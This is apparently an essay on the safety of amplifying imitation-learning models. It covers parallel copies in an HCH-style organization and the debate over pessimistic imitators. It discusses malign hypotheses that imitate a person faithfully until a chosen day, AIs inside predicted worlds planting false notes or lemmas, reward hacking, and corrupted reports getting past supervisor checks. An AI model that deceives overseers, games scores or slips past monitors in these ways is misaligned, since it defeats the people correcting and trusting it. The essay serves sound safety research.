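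Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from the people the imitator was copying, because the imitator gave simple, inhuman behaviour too much probability and training pushed the agent towards it. Selecting for success at s = 1% uses less than half of the 10-nat budget, so it should do less damage, but the budget has to cover the whole project. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent.

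Later papers support a similar conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates weaker KL penalties with more reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what the developers wanted. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for meeting constraints that a program can check, with a bonus for responses whose likelihood under a reference model fell within a chosen range. Without the lower limit on likelihood, the score for meeting the constraints rose from about 22 to 43, but the quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and response length fell from 485 to 106. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51, because the model could earn the bonus with responses that were too predictable. Of these three versions, only the one with both limits improved both scores.

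The same failure can happen without training. In best-of-N selection, developers draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score. If the AI's manuscript always scores highest, a single attack among the N draws will be selected, so the risk grows with N as it does with the number of independent cycles. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a version in which a learned filter first removes responses that look unsafe. An unsafe response is chosen if it passes the filter and outranks every safe candidate. In the experiments, the chance of outranking the safe candidates grew with N and drove the increase in unsafe choices. Under some conditions, an unsafe choice becomes almost certain as N grows, even though the filter's mistakes become vanishingly rare. Limiting how far selection can favour any response gives a bound that doesn't depend on N,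 much like p/φ, but it can't remove unsafe responses the filter let through.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the score of responses that look unlike the model's typical output, because the score is least reliable for them. This could work well on routine problems. It has a clear drawback for the mathematician, because the proof that developers are looking for would probably look unusual too, and so would get a lower score.

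Cohen and colleagues suggest changing the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of descriptions of the person that all fit the data reasonably well, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability, which it does less often over time. If the true description is in the set, any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the real person. However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator or a good approximation, and Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with one. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit the system's capability.

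The pessimistic imitator might even help against attacks from a predicted world. If no AI takes over that week under one plausible description, the imitator may give the AI's manuscript a probability close to zero. But the guarantee is only that the imitator won't give the attack more than its true probability. If that probability is 0.1%, selecting for success at s = 1% can still raise it to 10%.

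## Dividing the work among many predicted copies

Amplification by parallelization staffs an organization with predicted copies of the mathematician. The copy at the top receives the users' question and splits it into parts. Copies below her work on the parts, split them again if needed, and send back their results. Kosoy's example is a hierarchy in which each person assigns subtasks to their subordinates. A small team of users could also fill each role.

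The copies communicate only through fixed interfaces. A subordinate sees her task but not the project it belongs to, and her supervisor sees the finished report but not the work behind it. The model therefore needs only two kinds of prediction, which it uses for every copy:

P(subtasks | task) and P(report | task, results).

Each covers perhaps a day of the mathematician's life, with no notes from earlier runs.

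### One question, two levels down and back

HCH is the idealized version of such an organization. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man, Hugh, who can question a perfect imitation of himself. That imitation can consult another imitation, and so on without end. Christiano considered this his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment".

An endless chain of copies doesn't always determine a single answer. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it pointed out that many processes might satisfy the definition, some of them weird. For example, if every copy simply repeated what the next one told her, any answer would fit. An organization with a bottom level avoids this problem. HCH₀ is the person working alone, HCH₁ is the person with access to HCH₀, and HCHₙ is the person with access to HCHₙ₋₁.

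An example from Christiano and colleagues, comparing two designs for a public transit system, shows how HCH₂ works. In this version, the imitated user is a city planner choosing between a tram line and a fast bus route. The figures are invented.

1. The copy at the top asks one subordinate which design is more useful and another which costs less.
2. The copy working on costs asks one subordinate about construction and another about maintenance.
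3. The copies at the bottom answer from comparable projects. Construction would cost $900 million for the tram and $400 million for the buses. Maintenance would cost $10 million and $30 million a year.
4. The copy working on costs adds these up over thirty years. The tram comes to $1.2 billion and the buses to $1.3 billion. She then decides to discount future costs by 4% a year, which changes the totals to about $1.07 billion and $0.92 billion.
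5. She reports that the buses are about $150 million cheaper. The copy at the top weighs this against the report on usefulness and answers the users.

The discount rate reversed the result, but the copy at the top learns about the rate only if her subordinate mentions it. Christiano and colleagues list the trade-off between immediate and distant costs among the subquestions, and say that combining the answers requires value judgments. In an organization like this, copies far from the top make many of those judgments.

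### Why Kosoy changed her mind about the risk

Kosoy first ranked parallelization as the safest of the four methods. If 10,000 real people work for one day, only one day passes in the world. At a takeover rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a takeover during that day is about 0.0003%, and hiring more people doesn't change it. She therefore wrote that parallelization increases the risk only by O(1), a factor that stays below some fixed limit however many copies there are.

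This is very nearly right for a real organization. If each supervisor has ten subordinates, an organization with five levels has 11,111 people. If each supervisor needs half a day to hand out tasks and half a day to combine the results, the project takes five days, and the risk is 0.0014%. Another level would make the organization about ten times as large and add only one day.

She retracted the claim the same day. The model predicts each copy separately and samples a new outside world for each one. The 10,000 copies therefore live through 10,000 different versions of the same day, each with its own chance of containing a malign AI. Their combined exposure is 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the leakage formula for repeated cycles gives 1 − exp(−0.001 × 27.4), or about 2.7%. This is the same risk as for 27 years of repeated cycles, and about 10,000 times the risk in a single shared world.

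Parallelization can even be riskier than running weekly cycles in sequence, because each copy's day, like each cycle, may begin with a malign AI already in control. If the chance of this is 0.01% per start, the chance that it happens at least once is 63% for 10,000 copies, compared with 13% for 27 years of weekly cycles.

### Which outcomes belong to the same world?

The obvious remedy is to sample the outside world once and put every copy into that same sample. Kosoy wrote that this would need some correspondence between the possible outcomes at different points of the organization, and that she didn't know how to define one. She didn't elaborate, but a case with two copies shows why that is hard.

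Suppose one copy works on construction costs and the other on maintenance, and that for each of them, a malign AI controls the output in 0.1% of possible days. The chance that at least one copy is compromised is 0.1% if these are the same days for both, and 0.2% if they are different days. Both possibilities are consistent with the model's predictions about each copy on her own. We can't tell which is correct from the training data either, because the real planner received only one question on any given day, and there is no record of what she would have written that day in response to the other.

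In a detailed simulation, developers could separate the day's chance events, u, from the question, q, compute the person's output as f(q, u), and use the same u for every copy. But a predictor only has to learn the probability of each output given q, and many different choices of f and u produce the same probabilities. Reusing the random numbers that select each word wouldn't help, because once two predicted texts differ, the same number selects unrelated continuations. A number that leads to a rainy afternoon in one text might lead to a takeover in the other.

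The question a copy is given can also change what happens in its world. The copy working on construction may phone an engineer, who then opens an infected file that he would otherwise have left alone. It isn't clear which outcome for the other copy, who never made the call, counts as the same world.

The model could partly fix this by writing a detailed account of the day's outside events and giving it to every copy. If the account settled nine-tenths of the risk, the remaining tenth would still vary from copy to copy and add about 0.27%. Such an account would also tend to leave out a secret takeover.

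### Can supervisors catch a corrupted copy?

One advantage of independent worlds is that a successful attack usually affects only one copy, leaving thousands of honest ones. In a shared world, an AI that has taken over the planner's accounts could write every report.

One way to use this is to give each task to three copies and have an ordinary program accept any answer that at least two return. The table's figures are for 10,000 tasks and use the pessimistic assumption that corrupted copies always agree with each other.

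| Source of the attack | Independent worlds, one copy per task | Independent worlds, two out of three | One shared world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over during the day (0.1% a year) | 2.7% | 0.00002% | 0.0003% |
| AI in control from the start (0.01% per copy) | 63% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Voting removes nearly all of the extra risk, and in the first row it does better than a shared world would. This is a strong reply to the worry behind the retraction, but voting works only for tasks whose answers can match. Three honest copies will agree on whether a number is prime, while they will probably suggest three different lemmas to try next, which a supervisor then has to read and judge.

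When a supervisor has to judge reports herself, the shape of the organization matters. Take the five-level organization again, with ten subordinates per supervisor, and suppose that each supervisor independently catches a corrupted report with probability c. A corrupted copy d levels below the top gets past all her supervisors with probability (1 − c)ᵈ, and there are 10ᵈ copies at that level. Adding up the levels gives the following risk at 0.1% a year:

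| Chance that a supervisor catches a bad report (c) | Risk compared with a single copy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11,111 times | 3.0% |
| 50% | 781 times | 0.2% |
| 90% | 5 times | 0.0014% |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 0.0005% |

If the catch rate is above 90%, each level adds less risk than the one above it, so the total stays below a fixed limit however large the organization becomes. Kosoy's constant factor would then hold even without a shared world. With only two subordinates per supervisor, a catch rate above 50% would be enough.

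The weak assumption is that supervisors catch bad reports independently. They are all copies of the same person, so a report that deceives one will probably deceive the others. If they are all deceived by the same half of the bad reports, the leakage is about 1.5% instead of 0.2%. Narrower interfaces would help, because an AI that can report only a number has much less room to deceive than one that can write ten pages of argument.

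Evidence from AI agents covers only honest mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, and estimated how much extra work mistakes caused as they spread through a team. The factor was 17.2 when the team pooled its members' answers unchecked, and 4.4 when a coordinator reviewed them first. The effect on final results was far smaller: teams failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. A coordinator that catches careless errors may still miss deliberate deception.

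Dividing the work at least gives a supervisor intermediate results to check. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved short arithmetic problems correctly whether or not it split them into steps, but its solutions contained all the intermediate results when it split the problems and only 37% of them when it didn't.

### What happens when models divide a task

Kosoy considers parallelization the weakest method because the task has to be divisible. In 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a model learned all five toy tasks, but the researchers already knew a good way to divide each one. For example, their hand-written algorithm split the question of where item 7 lands after 50 scrambles into two smaller questions, first where it lands after 25 and then where an item in that new position lands after another 25. The problems grew from 8 items to 64 as the model improved.

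In the scrambling task, the second question depends on the answer to the first, so two helpers can't work on them at the same time. Christiano and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because one copy can start after another has finished. It matters more for Kosoy's organization, because a chain of 10,000 one-day steps takes 27 years in a shared world, however many copies are available, so the shared world loses its safety advantage. If each copy starts on her own version of the same day, the method is nearly the same as repeated cycles.

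*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest chain so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer had at least three more votes than any other. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

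If each answer is right with probability p, the task has s steps, and the winning answer must lead by k votes, the chance of a perfect run is at least roughly

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p at 99.9%, a system without voting would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand moves. With voting and a required lead of k = 3, it has a 99.9% chance of completing all of the roughly one million moves. If p is 99%, that chance drops to 34% with k = 3, but k = 4 raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes.

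Voting works only if mistakes are mostly independent and the right answer is the most common one. Both conditions held in this experiment. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times, although one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds to settle. But copies of one mathematician share her blind spots, and if she is more likely to get a step wrong than right, voting makes the error almost certain. The experiment also gave the model the strategy in advance, so it tested only execution, which Meyerson and colleagues distinguish from insight.

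Some newer systems let the model decide how to divide the work. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models that open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there, and return only the answer. This is essentially the interface in HCH. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5 a long text as a variable in a programming environment, where it could write code that called other models on parts of the text. On a task that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 58.0 with one level of calls, 65.5 with two and 76.0 with three.

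Much of that gain came from the programming environment, since the same system scored 43.9 when it couldn't call other models. The task also has only 20 questions. On questions about computer code, the scores for one, two and three levels were 62, 66 and 58, so deeper trees don't reliably help.

Dividing work among a team improves results on some tasks and worsens them on others. Kim and colleagues found that a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis (0.631 against 0.349). Its members could research different parts of a question at once. But on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, all four kinds of team did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. In one task, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object in three steps. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the inventory and craft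 the object, and spent much of its budget on messages.

These comparisons gave teams and single agents the same computing budget, but amplification can use much more. Christiano and colleagues stress that collaboration only has to help, even if it is inefficient. Predicting more copies might fix a team that fails because it runs out of budget, but it won't help if the team fails because no member can see the whole problem.

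Newer models show a similar split. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, draw a link between two steps of a task when the later step needs information from the earlier one. A bridge is a link whose removal would separate the task into two unconnected parts, which makes it a natural place to hand over work. They compared a single agent with three general-purpose team methods and with their own system, which starts a new agent only where it predicts a bridge. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna:

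| Type of task | Single agent | Best general-purpose team | Team divided at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.1 | 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a code repository | 54.1 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 67.2 | 74.4 |

Even when the work was divided in the right places, multiple agents didn't beat a single agent on the two programming tasks, where the steps depend closely on one another. The main experiments allowed at most four agents, and Yuan and colleagues found that adding more, or letting agents start further agents, didn't reliably help. These results are discouraging for an organization of 10,000 copies, though none of the benchmarks contains close to 10,000 days of work.

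Research on a conjecture probably includes some tasks that can be divided among copies and some that can't. Copies of the mathematician could easily share a literature search, a long list of special cases, or the checking of a finished proof. Hubinger worries that hard problems may require flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, in which case even a very large tree wouldn't solve them. For the conjecture, the insight may be the choice of which lemmas to prove, and the copy at the top has to make that choice before the copies below her can start.

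## Whether the imitator can be trusted, and how one bad prediction spreads

The comparison of the four methods assumed that the model writes what the mathematician would write. Even if it does, an AI in the predicted world can do harm. The model may also be flawed, and amplification runs it thousands of times, often on its own earlier output.

### Predicting a person and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that predicting a person is harder than being one. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The list's writer only had to pick primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. A mathematician can make a slip without any effort, while a model that predicts the slip has to know her well enough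 to anticipate it. Human ability therefore doesn't limit how capable a model trained on human text can become. Yudkowsky adds that it would be surprising if a system trained on this harder task ended up thinking the way people do. He compares such a system to an actress, who can play a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

This matters because the users want the mathematician's judgment and honesty as well as her style. If something else is playing her, they are also relying on its honesty.

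Christiano replied that models are nowhere near a perfect score, so the difficulty of getting one says little about what they learn. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games takes no special skill. He thinks it matters more whether a model reasons best while working out what people will say, or by writing out the reasoning a person would. If it forecasts the news better by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning than by guessing the outcome directly, then much of its forecasting ability comes from the steps it copied from people. He accepts that Yudkowsky is right about models that approach perfect prediction, but expects AI to transform the world well before models get that good.

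Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, used to believe that language models merely simulate the people who write text, and that they would stay safe if developers added only a little reward-based training. He now thinks this was a mistake, because a system has to choose actions for their consequences if it is to do useful work beyond human ability. Such a system has goals, and they may be the wrong ones however its developers trained it. Gillen grants that a true simulation of a person would have that person's goals. But it would have to stay faithful while the simulated person learned and reflected, and he expects this requirement to make the system so much less competent that nobody will build one.

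The way developers trained the leading models of 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Gillen. The models first learned to predict text, as Yudkowsky describes. Developers then rewarded them for success on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. *The Markovian Thinker*, for example, rewarded its model for correct final answers, whether or not any mathematician would have reasoned the same way. This kind of training also makes Yudkowsky's argument less important in practice, because rewarding models for correct answers gives them a more direct way to surpass human ability than predicting difficult text does.

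The best imitations of particular people come from these same general-purpose models. Park and colleagues gave a language model an interview with a person and told it to answer as that person, which is close to Yudkowsky's example of hiring an actress. Someone might still build a dedicated simulator of people, but current results provide little evidence about how faithful it would be.

### Explanations that fit until a chosen day

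A Bayesian imitator starts by giving each hypothesis about the person a prior weight, typically a smaller one if the hypothesis takes longer to describe. Whenever the person acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave her action, so hypotheses that predict her badly soon lose influence.

One hypothesis describes the mathematician. Another describes an agent with its own aims, which works out what she would write and writes exactly that until some important day, when it writes something that serves its aims instead. Both hypotheses fit every page she has ever written, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. If the second hypothesis dominates on that day, the model outputs the agent's harmful page.

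Researchers call this a malign hypothesis. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues used similar descriptions in their theorem about reinforcement learning, but there a reward-seeking policy had to find and exploit them. A malign hypothesis itself determines when its prediction goes wrong, and this can happen even if nobody selects for high scores. The bad prediction is also a real failure of imitation, because the mathematician would not have written that page in any likely future.

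### An imitator that asks when in doubt

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that doesn't have to work out which hypothesis is true. The pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Bengio and colleagues takes the same approach. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights of its hypotheses, using only the actions that the person chose herself.
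2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it, where α is a very small number.
3. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the person and does whatever she chooses.

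In this invented example, the mathematician can continue her proof, change her approach or write a harmful page. Each cell lists the probabilities of those actions, in that order.

| | Ordinary day | The chosen day |
|---|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis A | 70%, 30%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| Honest hypothesis B | 60%, 40%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| Malign hypothesis | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Imitator acts alone | 60%, 30%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
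| Imitator asks her | 10% | 100% |

On the chosen day, the imitator always queries the real mathematician. She continues her proof or changes her approach. The malign hypothesis gave both actions a probability of zero, so it loses all its weight.

As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, it never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the person would. With probability θ it asks the person instead, and she acts as she normally would. An action she would take with probability p therefore happens with probability at most p(1 + θ). The factors of 1 + θ multiply over many steps, so the guarantee depends on θ becoming small.

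Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and |A| the number of possible actions, and define

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most s, which is finite, so θ has to shrink towards zero. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true hypothesis is at most α/w. Now take a bad event that would have probability p within t steps if the person did everything herself. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true hypothesis never dropped, has an upper bound that is roughly

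t²s / (ln(1/p))³

when p is tiny. If she would never cause the event, the bound is zero. Otherwise it falls very slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of p.

These bounds are far too large to be useful directly. In a toy example, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses. If these all begin with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow a question at every step for longer than anyone could run the system. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run. Clients needed a recommendation in roughly three-eighths of the steps, so it asked in about 4% of the steps that required a decision. No client left because of bad recommendations. This suggests the method can work far better than the theorem guarantees, at least when the hypotheses are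 simple and none is deceptive.

The proof requires the true hypothesis to be in the imitator's set. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, because any computational model of a person will differ from her somewhat. Developers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. The world must also respond the same way to an action whether the imitator or the person chose it.

For amplification, the person must also be available to answer. With repeated cycles, the users can give the real mathematician the notes from cycle 300 and let her work for a week. In an organization of copies, they can give her one of the tasks for a day. But they can't question the mathematician of 2036, so this protection suits the methods that use short predictions. Each question may take her a week, so the number of questions matters a great deal.

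### How many questions would it take?

The forum post announcing the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, led to a long discussion of this in February 2021. Christiano opened with a hard case. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, every false hypothesis recommends the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic. The imitator can't distinguish a lone true warning from a lone false one, so it has to query the human every time. It needs N queries when the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/N, and Christiano thought that weight was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a human.

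Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case, but called the case a preposterous picture of the real world. Most false hypotheses will fail on ordinary text, many at a time. If each question eliminates half of them by weight, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The hypotheses that remain, both honest and malign, can predict her.

Kosoy replied with a sketch that covers both stages. She assumed for simplicity that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that every hypothesis makes definite predictions. Let δ be a lower bound on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and ϵ an upper bound on the total prior weight of all malign ones. The imitator discards everything with a weight below δ. On each round, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the same for 1. Then:

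- if p₀ > p₁ + ϵ, or p₁ = 0, output 0;
- if p₁ > p₀ + ϵ, or p₀ = 0, output 1;
- otherwise, ask the user.

Malign hypotheses can shift the balance by at most ϵ, so a lead of more than ϵ means that the honest hypotheses would have produced the same answer on their own. While the surviving weight is much larger than ϵ, the imitator asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, and each answer removes about half of the weight. This takes about log(1/ϵ) questions. After that, only about ϵ of weight is left, and each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ. The total is therefore of the order of

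log(1/ϵ) + ϵ/δ.

If ϵ is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, this is about 10 + 1,000 questions. Nearly all of them come from the ratio of malign weight to true weight, which is the main point of disagreement in the thread.

Christiano accepted the calculation but gave a significant probability to ϵ/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Asking that many questions would take about 40 trillion years at a billion a second. He reasoned that a good model of a person might be a trillion bits long, and it wouldn't surprise him if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Each extra bit halves a model's prior weight, so 100 bits would give a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰. For real people, whose behaviour is partly random, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio, since a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly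 instead of making one obvious false prediction.

Cohen's best guess was that the malign model is the longer one, because it has to compute what the mathematician would do and decide when to depart from it. The part that computes her behaviour should be simpler by itself. Christiano objected that a program's parts aren't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, as a small compressed file unpacks into a large one. A malign hypothesis might similarly be a short description of an agent that works out a long description of the mathematician. He added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need to ask any questions, because developers could just use the simplest model. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

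The number of questions the imitator must ask also depends on timing. One question can eliminate a thousand malign hypotheses if they all depart from her behaviour on the same day, but it may take a thousand questions if each departs on a different day. Cohen argued that they have little reason to spread out, since a hypothesis that departs early is eliminated and gains nothing from having used up one of her answers. Christiano expected competent ones to depart when the imitator was unlikely to ask.

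Neither estimate is based on a measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. In the same discussion, Hubinger raised the more practical difficulty that developers use gradient descent, which adjusts a single network a little at a time, instead of keeping a large population of weighted hypotheses. He thinks most of the danger comes from the ways this differs from ideal Bayesian reasoning. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking the person when the networks disagree. But Hubinger cited evidence that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, in which case they might all make the same bad prediction. Even if this could be fixed, Christiano worried that keeping many hypotheses running would multiply the computation needed to use the model by about ϵ/δ.

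### Whether better imitation produces agents

In 2020, Kosoy favoured imitation because a large enough model might be able to represent a human mind exactly. She later argued that this may not be enough, because the description of a brain is very long and so gets a tiny prior weight in any system that prefers simple explanations. She thinks transformers, the networks behind today's language models, roughly have this preference.

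A clever reasoner could shorten the description by using what it knows about the rest of the world, such as how brains evolved. A plain hypothesis that did this would have to model much of that world and then specify where the mathematician's brain is in it, which might take too much computation and too many bits. A description of an intelligent agent that works this out for itself might be much shorter. Kosoy also believes that reasoning at this level can't be fully separated from having goals. The best explanation of the mathematician's writing could then be an agent that produces it for its own purposes.

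She expected this to happen before a model could infer facts about human brains from the wider world, and thought the language models of the time had not yet reached that point. She also warned that she had worked out some of these ideas only that day. Another commenter objected that such an agent may be simple to describe but too slow to run in a network, which has limited computation for each prediction. Kosoy answered that emulating a brain already takes so much computation that the agent would add little. Christiano noted that it was easier to make existing models plan by having them imitate people who plan than by giving them a prediction task that required planning. He considered this weak evidence that the change would come later.

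### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few of those who might would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. Since training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts extinction should have to justify every step of the scenario.

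One such story, attributed to Christiano, explains how a malign hypothesis might gain weight. One possible explanation of the data is a simple universe containing intelligent beings. The beings guess that someone may be running their universe as a hypothesis to predict data, so they broadcast likely data from important worlds, including ours. If the broadcast matches the mathematician's writing for long enough, the predictor relies on it, and the beings can insert a well-timed false page. Christiano considers this possible rather than likely.

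Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings must have some way of choosing which worlds to imitate. A hypothesis that samples directly from the same set of worlds would fit the data equally well without the beings, so it should be simpler. They add that if the story with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too. Kosoy made a similar argument in the 2021 thread, that such a large malign weight would mean we almost certainly live in a malign simulation. Kosoy later marked that argument as wrong. Cohen and Hutter's first reply is stronger, but it again assumes that removing the agent shortens a description, which Christiano disputes.

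They also consider an agent that forms inside a neural network, imitates people during training to avoid being changed, and acts on its own goals after release. They argue that it has no reason to believe in a world that continues after the next adjustment to the network, because nothing in its task depends on one. They also argue that the agent's only useful job during training is to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. A component that always approves could do the same job, so training should gradually replace the agent with one. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive, especially for networks that use the same parameters for several purposes.

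These arguments give good reason to think that pure imitation is much safer than training a system to pursue long-term goals, which Cohen and Hutter regard as a serious extinction risk. They are less reassuring about amplification. A hypothesis can match the mathematician on all past data and still depart from her tomorrow. Past data is also less informative about 10,000 copies of one person working together, or about someone who has had 500 attempts at the same week. And if developers also reward the model for correct answers, it is no longer purely an imitator.

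### One bad page in the notes

Suppose that in cycle 40 of 500, the model outputs a page of notes that the mathematician would not have written. The page may come from a malign hypothesis or from an AI in the predicted world. It lists a lemma as proven, but the lemma is false in a way that helps whatever produced the page. In cycle 41, the model faithfully predicts the mathematician, who reads the page and builds on it. She is honest, and so is everyone who reads her notes in later cycles.

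If each later cycle has an independent 1% chance of exposing the page, the page has about a 1% chance of surviving to the end. If the chance per cycle is 0.1%, it survives 63% of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption. The same person reads the page every time with no memory of earlier readings, so whatever persuaded her in cycle 41 will probably persuade her again in cycle 42.

The damage is at least reversible, because the model has not changed and the users can keep every set of notes. If they find the false lemma in the final version, they can return to cycle 39 and repeat the rest.

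Notes can also cause trouble when nobody has tampered with them. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding a predictor's output back in as part of the next situation, because a year's research is much less likely to appear overnight than to take a year. The model may treat the notes on the mathematician's desk as evidence about her world. If it gives a 0.01% chance to a malign AI already being active on Monday, and a one-in-a-million chance to such notes existing without one, then the notes raise the probability of a malign AI to about 99%, and the model predicts the rest of the week accordingly. It might instead conclude, correctly, that the notes came from a predictive model like itself, but it may not assume that model is safe.

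So developers would need the model to treat the notes as something the developers placed on the desk, without drawing conclusions about who could have written them. In describing the method, Kosoy seems to assume the model will do this, but a language model that simply continues text has no obvious way to do so.

### One bad answer in the training data

Distillation trains the next model to reproduce the bad output. If one in a thousand of M₂'s training answers is corrupt, an accurate M₂ will give a corrupt answer to similar questions about one time in a thousand. Throwing away one set of notes no longer helps, because the bad behaviour can appear in any project that uses M₂.

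In the next round, the mathematician consults M₂ many times for each answer, and each call is another chance of a corrupt reply. In the following table, 0.1% of M₁'s answers are corrupt and there are no new attacks. She makes 20 calls per answer and catches each corrupt reply independently with a fixed probability. If she misses even one, her own answer is corrupt.

| Share of corrupt replies she catches | Corrupt answers from M₅ | Corrupt answers from M₁₀ |
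|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 99% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 34% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.0002% | Nearly zero |

Each corrupt reply leads, on average, to 20 × (1 − c) corrupt replies in the next round, where c is the share she catches. The corruption dies out if she catches more than 95% and grows until it takes over if she catches less. Using more assistants makes each round more capable but also raises the catch rate she needs. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes could greatly overstate how often she would catch replies that an AI designed to get past her.

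Hubinger and colleagues describe a way for the corruption to spread regardless of what she catches. Training the next model on a model's output gives it evidence that AIs write this kind of text, which makes it more likely to predict AIs in general. The models may also start to predict the final result of the whole procedure. This could be harmless, since the users wanted that result anyway and predicting it correctly would only save them time. But one of the models might instead predict a malign superintelligence that is pretending to take part in the procedure. Any other model that tries to predict the final result then has to predict that superintelligence as well, so M₃ could go wrong because of what it predicts M₈ will do, even before anyone has trained M₈.

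The procedure may also have several possible final results, each consistent with the predictions that led to it. Suppose M₃ has to judge whether a design for an AI system is safe, and it gives the answer it predicts the finished model will give. The finished model learned from the answers of earlier models, including M₃. If these models all predict the same answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe", the procedure settles on that answer even if no one examines the design.

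In theory, this can't happen if the mathematician always splits a question into strictly simpler ones. Every chain of questions then ends in something a person can answer alone, which leaves only one stable outcome. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people can always split questions this way, and any real procedure stops after a finite number of rounds. Several outcomes might then be possible, and the early models' predictions would determine which one occurs. If those predictions are biased towards outcomes that make the world easier to predict, the result could be very unsafe, even with no malign AI involved.

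### Errors that nobody chose

Ordinary errors also spread, but in a different way. Cohen and colleagues review a result by Ross and Bagnell about an imitator that makes a mistake with probability ε each day in the situations the person would normally get into. In the worst case, an early mistake can spoil nearly all the days after it, and the expected number of bad days over T days can reach about T²ε. If the imitator can recover from mistakes, a better training method reduces this to about Tε.

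With ε at 0.1% and a working year of 250 days, the first bound is 62.5 bad days and the second is a quarter of a day. Over ten continuous years, the first bound is 6,250 bad days, more than the 2,500 days available, so it guarantees nothing. Splitting the same ten years into 500 separate weeks lowers the first bound to 12.5 bad days, because each week starts again from the same Monday. This is a real advantage of short cycles, but the total leaves out mistakes that can pass from one week to the next through the notes.

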